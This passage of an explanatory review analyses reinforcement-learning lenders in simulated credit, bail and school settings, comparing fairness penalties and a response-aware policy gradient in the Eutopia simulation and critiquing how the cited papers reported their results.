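The main lending test used credit scores from 1 to 10, with starting scores and repayment probabilities based on real US data for black and white borrowers. A repaid loan raised the score by one and a default lowered it by one. Each approval cost the lender 0.8 and each repayment returned 1, so the lender gained 0.2 on a repaid loan and lost 0.8 on a default. It broke even at a repayment probability of 80%.

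The published rewards include the 1,000 units of money that each agent started with, but the figures in the table exclude them. ELBERT is Xu and colleagues' method, and A-PPO appears in the paper as POCAR.

| Method | Outcomes available | Profit | True gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Approved applicants | 625 | 0.38 |
| A-PPO | Approved applicants | 627 | 0.37 |
| ELBERT | Approved applicants | 630 | 0.30 |
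| FOCOPS | Approved applicants | 627 | 0.41 |
| A-PPO with all labels | All applicants | 157 | 0.05 |
| SELLF | Approved applicants | 246 | 0.03 |
| SELLF, semi-stochastic | Approved applicants | 326 | 0.05 |

A-PPO, ELBERT and FOCOPS were about as unfair as plain PPO and earned about as much, as one would expect if their penalties had nothing to penalize. SELLF nearly closed the gap (to 0.05 in the written results, not 0.03), but its profit was 61% lower than PPO's. Including the starting money makes the drop look like only 23%.

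SELLF earned more than the version of A-PPO that had every label. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute this to SELLF approving risky applicants more readily, which could be profitable in the same way as lending to the investment candidates in the first section. But the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because A-PPO also has a different penalty. Testing SELLF with all the labels would have given a cleaner comparison. Each method was also trained only once before its ten test runs, so chance in training could account for part of the difference.

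The semi-stochastic version refuses anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25% and decides the other cases at random, as ordinary SELLF does. This breaks the condition that everyone must have some chance of approval, yet it earned 80 more than ordinary SELLF and had a gap of only 0.05. Lending to the least promising applicants seems to have reduced profit substantially while adding only a little fairness.

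### Agents that approved nobody

The bail simulation mentioned in the worked example used US data on reoffending, with equal opportunity as the fairness measure. Here "approval" means release, and a "default" means that the person reoffends. The two methods described in that example as releasing nobody were FOCOPS and semi-stochastic SELLF. FOCOPS kept exactly its starting 1,000 units, but semi-stochastic SELLF averaged 999.4, so it must have released a few people.

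Each approval subtracted 0.9 from the agent's reward, so a successful release earned 0.1 and a wrong one lost 0.9. On average, the agent lost reward by releasing anyone with less than a 90% chance of not reoffending. Releasing people didn't increase later rewards either, because the only thing that changed in this simulation was that reoffending added to a person's record. The fairness penalty also didn't discourage the agent from refusing everyone.

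No method finished above 1,000 under any of the three fairness measures, so refusing everyone was probably close to the best policy for this reward. The semi-stochastic rule made refusing everyone easier to reach, since a policy that would release each person with probability 20% releases nobody under a 25% cutoff. Ordinary SELLF kept releasing some people and finished with 999.3 and a gap of 0.04.

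FOCOPS probably released nobody under accuracy parity either, because it again finished with exactly 1,000 in every test run. This time its disparity was 0.13, the highest of the seven methods, though the same policy can look perfectly fair on another measure. An agent that releases nobody is right only about the people who would have reoffended, and the groups' reoffending rates differed by about 0.13.

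*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) treats the decision to keep approving applicants as an optimal stopping problem. A lender that discounts future rewards should keep approving until the evidence is bad enough, and then stop for good. A run of early defaults can therefore make it optimal for the lender to permanently refuse a group of good borrowers.

### Disparities that no method could reduce

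Under qualification parity, all seven methods ended the lending test with a gap of 0.42, barely below the initial 0.43. Even A-PPO with all the labels did no better, so missing information doesn't explain the result. Nearly half of the black borrowers started in the two lowest score classes, where people default more than half the time. Loans to them lower their scores on average, and refusals leave their scores unchanged. The bail simulation had the same difficulty, with gaps of 0.13 or 0.14 for every method.

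Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that SELLF's incentive to approve applicants may be one reason it earned more than PPO in the lending test with qualification parity. If so, an auxiliary reward led the agent to a more profitable policy. But SELLF earned 612 units and PPO 607, a small difference given that SELLF's results varied by about 29 units between test runs. FOCOPS and ELBERT, which have no such incentive, both earned about 627. The result is therefore not evidence that PPO was stuck in a poor local optimum.

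The school simulation used data from a Brazilian national exam. An agent chose students for a preparatory course that made them more likely to pass. With qualification parity, SELLF and A-PPO with all the labels reached a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for PPO, and no method got below 0.05. The disadvantaged group's pass rate rose under every method, and rose most under SELLF. With equal opportunity, SELLF cut the gap from PPO's 0.27 to 0.04 but earned 24% less. With accuracy parity in lending, SELLF's gap was 0.07, larger than PPO's 0.04. Correct decisions already earn the lender money, so PPO's policy had little of this unfairness to begin with, and SELLF's extra approvals added some.

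### Who pays for the missing evidence

Exploration can hurt borrowers as well as lenders, because a person who gets a loan as an experiment and defaults ends up with a worse credit record. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, also warn that random approvals can give two similar applicants different decisions, which could violate European non-discrimination law. They simulated ten quarters of lending and compared several ways of choosing uncertain applicants to approve. The results differed little from one another or from those of a lender that didn't explore. Only a method that also estimated the gains and losses from rejected applicants clearly reduced disparities, and it sacrificed little or no profit when the repayment data were biased.

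A lender could instead approve a random sample once and use it to check its models. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used such a sample from a real micro-lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. They found that testing a scoring model on previously accepted clients gave misleading results, and that correcting the evaluation was more useful than reject inference, which improved the models only modestly. Their results suggest that using a corrected evaluation to decide how many people to approve could raise a lender's profit by about 8%.

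A lender can learn more from a small sample of missing outcomes by choosing which ones to look for. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, hid known loan repayments and then revealed some of them to measure how much this narrowed the possible range of a model's largest errors. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random narrowed that range by 16%, while revealing the most informative ones narrowed it by 61%.

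## The Eutopia simulation: when applicants react to the lender

The lender in the previous section knew who had applied, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Someone who expects a refusal may never apply, and then the lender has no record of them. In a New York Fed survey in February 2025, 8.5% of respondents had needed credit but had not applied because they expected a refusal, the highest share since the survey began in 2013 (Fortune, 2025). In a British poll of 3,101 adults reported in Fair4All Finance's *‘No means never’*, 36% of women and 30% of men said that an earlier refusal had put them off applying.

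*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A lending policy is performative in the same sense if it changes who applies. When a lender rejects most applicants from a group and fewer of its members apply as a result, the lender has less data about the group and is less likely to discover its mistakes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the idea to agents that learn from rewards.

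The table shows why this can mislead a learner. It gives a lender's profit in an invented case where strict lending discourages applicants.

| | 40 people apply, as they do after strict lending | 100 people apply, as they do after generous lending |
|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | 10 | 25 |
| Generous policy | 8 | 20 |

A lender that looks only at its current applicants will prefer the strict policy, which earns more in both columns. But a lender that stays strict ends up with 40 applicants and a profit of 10, while one that stays generous has 100 applicants and earns 20. The strict policy is "stable" because it is the best policy for the applicants who remain after reacting to it, while the generous policy is "optimal" because it earns the most after applicants react. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a later survey with the same main title, distinguishes learning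 about a population from steering it, and this lender can double its profit only by steering its applicants.

In *Simulating Eutopia*, published in July 2026, Vedant Palit, Udvas Das and colleagues built a lending simulation in which applicants react this way. They used it to compare fairness penalties on the lender's decisions with penalties on what happens to borrowers' wealth.

### Loans, wealth and applications

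Eutopia has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth of 10,000 to 200,000 dollars comes from a public dataset on US incomes. Each person always asks for the same amount, 30,000 dollars on average. The lender earns 18% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan on a default, so its expected profit at each step is

$$\sum_i p_i\,a_i\,\ell_i\,\bigl[0.18\,(1-d_i) - d_i\bigr],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that person $i$ applies, $a_i$ is the probability that the lender approves, $\ell_i$ is the size of the loan and $d_i$ is the probability of default. The lender breaks even at a default probability of 0.18/1.18, or 15.3%.

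Default probabilities run evenly from 5% for the wealthiest person in each group to 25% for the poorest, and they never change. Men and women as groups are therefore equally likely to default, although men start out richer. A lender that knew everyone's default probability would approve the safest 51% of each group.

A borrower who repays gains wealth equal to 17% of the loan (a 35% return on investing the money, minus the interest), or 5,100 dollars on an average loan. Refusals and defaults leave wealth unchanged, so the harm from over-lending in Liu and colleagues' model cannot occur here.

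The rate of applications from group $g$ follows a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while:

$$I_g(t) = f(\mu_g) + 0.3\sum_{t_j < t} e^{-2(t-t_j)}.$$

The sum runs over the times $t_j$ of past approvals in the group. One approval brings in roughly 0.3/2 = 0.15 extra applications, nearly all of them within 3.5 units of time. The base rate $f$ depends on the group's mean wealth $\mu_g$ relative to the average $\bar\mu$ of the two groups:

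$$f(\mu_g) = 4\,\max\bigl(0.5,\ 2\,[1 + 2(\mu_g/\bar\mu - 1)]\bigr).$$

If men are 10% richer than average and women 10% poorer, the base rates are 9.6 and 6.4, so men apply 50% more often. More applications lead to more loans, which lead to more wealth, so the men's lead grows. Individuals do not remember their own refusals, so a refused group applies less mainly because it falls behind in wealth.

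### Two ways to learn

The ordinary learner uses the policy gradient from the first section, which makes a decision more likely if it turned out better than average. The other learner uses an algorithm from Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*. They prove that when the environment depends on the policy $\pi$, the gradient of the return is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Bigl(A_t\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla\log P_\pi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr] + \nabla r_\pi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)\right].$$

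$A_t$ is the advantage, $P_\pi$ is the transition rule and $r_\pi$ is the reward. The term with $\nabla\log\pi$ is the ordinary gradient. The term with $P_\pi$ accounts for the effect of a policy change on the population, and the last term accounts for its effect on the reward for a given decision. If nobody reacts to the policy, both extra terms are zero. In a small grid world, Basu and colleagues reached an average return of about 18 with this method, while an algorithm that searches for a stable policy stayed near zero.

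For Eutopia, Palit and colleagues implemented the idea with a simplified copy of the simulator that tracks each group's mean wealth and application rate through an episode. The software differentiates through the whole episode to find how each approval affects later applications and profit. The response-aware learner therefore has the equations for how people react, which a real lender would have to estimate.

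Both learners had the same network and the same twelve inputs, including the applicant's wealth and group but not the default probability. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. The researchers then deployed each one for 3,000 more episodes, in which it kept learning and people's wealth carried over from one episode to the next. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

### Approving almost everyone

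Eutopia measures loans in thousands of dollars, and the profits and wealth gaps below use the same unit. With profit as its only reward, the ordinary learner made 1.09 million. It approved nearly everyone, as the trained bank in *MAFE* did, although, unlike that bank, it was not rewarded for admissions. A fixed rule that approves everyone made 1.13 million. The response-aware learner made 7.50 million, and a rule with access to the true default probabilities made 8.96 million.

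Approving everyone earns so little because the average default probability, 15%, is just below the break-even point of 15.3%. The average loan of 30,000 dollars brings in only 90 dollars. If the lender approved only applicants below the break-even point, it would earn about 930 dollars per applicant. The small profit may also explain why the ordinary learner came to approve everyone. In the worked example, the average approval lost money, so an agent that couldn't yet tell applicants apart drifted towards refusing everyone. Here the average approval makes a little money, so the agent would drift towards approval instead.

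Judging by the published settings, approving everyone was probably not a local optimum for the ordinary learner. A far better policy clearly existed, and the learner's network could have represented it, but a policy is a local optimum only if no small change to it raises the return. At the start of deployment, wealth still ranks the people in each group by risk, so the learner could have refused a few of the poorest applicants. An average loan to someone with a 25% default probability loses 3,450 dollars. Refusing it also leads to about 0.15 fewer later applications, but those are worth only about 14 dollars to a lender that approves everyone, so refusing a few of these people would have raised profit straight away.

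The ordinary learner more likely stalled because its gradient was weak and noisy. About 11 people apply at each step, and it gives all of them the same advantage, so a sensible refusal gets the same credit as a bad approval made at the same step. The response-aware learner avoids this by calculating the effect of each approval separately, which has little to do with anticipating people's reactions. In Eutopia, people react to approvals and wealth, not directly to the policy, so the rewards that follow an approval already include the reaction. The ordinary gradient should therefore be right on average for effects within an episode.

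Results from soft actor-critic (SAC), another ordinary learner, support this explanation. SAC learns to estimate the value of each action and has no model of how applicants react. It made between 6.9 and 7.0 million under four of the six fairness rewards described below, when the fairness term had almost no weight for most of deployment. Most of the jump from 1.09 to 7.50 million was therefore possible without anticipating applicants' reactions. Palit and colleagues left SAC out of their main comparison because it settled on nearly the same cutoff under most rewards.

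### Six fairness rewards and a moving multiplier

The six rewards combine two things to measure with three ways of comparing the groups:

| | Equality of outcome | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Sum (social welfare) | Reward for the total of the groups' mean wealth | Reward for the total of their true positive rates |
| Minimum (Rawlsian max-min) | Reward for the lower mean wealth | Reward for the lower true positive rate |
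| Gap (fairness Lagrangian) | Penalty on the difference in mean wealth | Penalty on the difference in true positive rates |

The agent maximises the average of profit plus $\lambda C$ when $C$, the quantity in the table, is the sum or the minimum, and the average of profit minus $\lambda C$ when $C$ is the gap. The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, as described in the first section. After each episode, it changes by 0.1 times the relative violation of a target, but stays between 0.0001 and 10. The tolerance for the gap in true positive rates is 0.10, so a gap of 0.20 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 and a gap of 0.01 lowers it by 0.09. This multiplier starts deployment at 0.5, so six episodes with a gap of 0.01 bring it down to 0.0001.

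The table gives the response-aware learner's results. The ratio compares men's average gain in wealth with women's.

| Reward | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Ratio | Never got a loan (men, women) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 | – | None |
| True positive rates, gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 | 24%, 21% | Fell to the floor |
| True positive rates, minimum | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 | 26%, 15% | Fell to the floor |
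| True positive rates, sum | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 | 25%, 17% | Fell to the floor |
| Wealth, gap | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 | 0%, 0% | Moved between floor and cap |
| Wealth, gap, fixed weight | 4.91 | 46.5 | 1.05 | 1%, 1% | Held at 1.87 |
| Wealth, minimum | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 | 0%, 0% | Rose to the cap |
| Wealth, sum | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 | 6%, 0% | Fell to the floor |

None of these rewards led the ordinary learner to a profitable policy. With five of them, it approved nearly everyone and made a profit of 1.10 to 1.13 million. The penalty on the wealth gap made it approve only about a third of applications, and its profit fell to 0.37 million.

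### Why equal approval rates left the wealth gap open

For the response-aware learner, the penalty on the gap in true positive rates reduced profit by less than 1% and the wealth gap by only 8%. The lender met the tolerance early, and the multiplier fell to its floor within 40 episodes, after which the agent was in effect training on profit alone.

It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. The average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. This is another case of the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described, though here it comes from unequal numbers of applications rather than from defaults.

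Keeping the multiplier higher would probably have changed little, because the lender was already treating the two groups' applications alike, and a penalty on a gap of almost zero is almost zero at any weight. The multiplier's fall shows that the requirement was too easy to meet while wealth was diverging.

Wealth gaps behave differently, because the richer group's extra applications keep reopening them. The penalty also acts on each loan. It charges the lender for creating wealth in the richer group and pays it for creating wealth in the poorer one. For a loan of average size, counting only the immediate reward, the best cutoffs are:

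| Multiplier | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve up to 15.3% default risk | Approve up to 15.3% |
| 1.87 | Approve up to 10.5% | Approve up to 19.5% |
| 10 (the cap) | Refuse everyone | Approve everyone |

This explains why the moving multiplier cost the lender so much profit. The multiplier spent about half of deployment at its cap, where the lender does best by refusing the richer group's safest borrowers and approving the poorer group's riskiest. As men and women alternated as the richer group, both got plenty of loans, but the lender kept only 1.30 million of its 7.50 million profit.

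With the multiplier fixed at 1.87, the lender favoured the poorer group less strongly and made a profit of 4.91 million, about two thirds of the profit-only result. It approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and the two groups applied about equally often. The wealth gap grew from 13.2 to 46.5, but each group's mean wealth rose by about 750, whereas refusing everyone would have kept the gap at 13.2 without helping either group.

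Palit and colleagues recommend a "dynamic" fairness reward and list the 4.91 million in their main results under the same heading as the moving multipliers. But in their own results, the fixed weight gave a higher profit and a smaller gap than the moving multipliers did. They chose a fixed weight of 1.87 because the moving multipliers for the two gap penalties happened to cross there during training, and they report no others. They also didn't give the ordinary learner a fixed weight, so comparing its 0.37 million with the 4.91 million isn't fair.

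SAC did even better with the wealth-gap penalty and a moving multiplier, earning a profit of 5.26 million with a gap of 8. There is therefore a stronger case for penalising the wealth gap than for using the response-aware algorithm.

### When women overtook men

The rewards for total wealth and for the poorer group's wealth produced large gaps in the opposite direction. Under both, the lender at first favoured women, who overtook men and then widened their lead by applying more often. Under the reward for the poorer group's wealth, women ended up with 790 loans each and men with 80.

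This reward should have switched to helping men once they became the poorer group. By about episode 1,000, however, the response-aware learner was approving everyone in all ten runs, and its policy no longer responded to the groups' wealth. Palit and colleagues consider this the best policy for welfare, but the reward at that point gave no credit for women's wealth, so risky loans to women only lost money. The learner more likely got stuck. The code limits how extreme the policy's outputs can be, and once an output reaches the limit, the gradient through it is zero. The response-aware learner ended up with the same poor policy as the ordinary one.

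### Who never got a loan

Equal averages can hide large differences within a group. Under the three rewards based on true positive rates, men had a higher average than women, but about a quarter of men never received a loan in 3,000 episodes, compared with 15% to 21% of women.

Women also applied less and less. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5% to 7% early in deployment. It then fell to 1.8% under the gap penalty, 3.5% under the sum and 5% under the minimum, while men's share rose to between 9% and 12%. The lender's true positive rates for women and men stayed nearly equal throughout, because these rates count only people who apply.

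Under the fixed penalty on the wealth gap, only 1% of each group never received a loan, but about a fifth of the loans went to the most-served tenth of each group. The moving multiplier made less profit but spread loans more evenly within each group, with 12% to 13% going to the most-served tenth. The gap between groups doesn't measure this benefit.

Dankloff and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulation, where refused applicants can leave for good. Without a fairness constraint, the share of people still applying after one round differed by 26.6 percentage points between the two groups. Yet the bank's long-term unfairness score was lower than in a version where nobody could leave, because many disadvantaged applicants had left and were no longer counted. An equal-opportunity constraint cut the difference to 4.2 points but raised the long-term unfairness score.

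### How far the results carry

Some of the average wealth gaps in Eutopia understate the gaps in individual runs. Palit and colleagues averaged the signed gaps over ten seeds and then took the absolute value, so runs in which men finished wealthier offset runs in which women did. Under the minimum true positive rate, the average gap of 208 has a standard deviation of 1,329, so typical runs probably ended with gaps of around 1,000. Under the moving penalty on the wealth gap, this method gives an average of 72, but the absolute gaps in individual runs average 252.

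The result is also sensitive to how strongly people react. Doubling both the effect of approvals on applications and the wealth gain from a repaid loan raised the average gap in a run from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. Halving both reduced the average gap to 96. These tests used the moving multiplier, so they don't show how robust the fixed weight is.

The comparison between the two kinds of fairness is also somewhat uneven, because their rewards assign credit differently. The wealth rewards credit each approval with its own contribution, while the true-positive rewards give everyone at a step an equal share of a term calculated before the lender decides, so a decision can affect only later terms. This design may account for some of the weakness of the true-positive rewards.

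Because default probabilities in Eutopia are fixed, a loan never makes anyone a safer borrower. This removes one of the main reasons for a patient lender to take risks. The investment candidates in the first section, by contrast, became profitable after a first loan. The simulation also avoids much of the selective-labels problem. The inputs describing applicants leave out default probabilities, but the training reward uses those probabilities to calculate expected profit, and the true positive rates include creditworthy people whom the lender refused.

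The experiment included only one response-aware algorithm. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another with the same aim, and testing it in Eutopia would help separate the benefit of anticipating applicants' reactions from that of a cleaner gradient.

Most importantly, the researchers assumed how applicants react rather than estimating it from lending data. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that Black and Hispanic applicants in the United States were particularly likely to report being denied credit or offered less than they had asked for, yet they applied at rates similar to those of white and Asian borrowers. These figures cover race rather than sex and combine all lenders, but they show nothing like Eutopia's four-to-one difference in applications.
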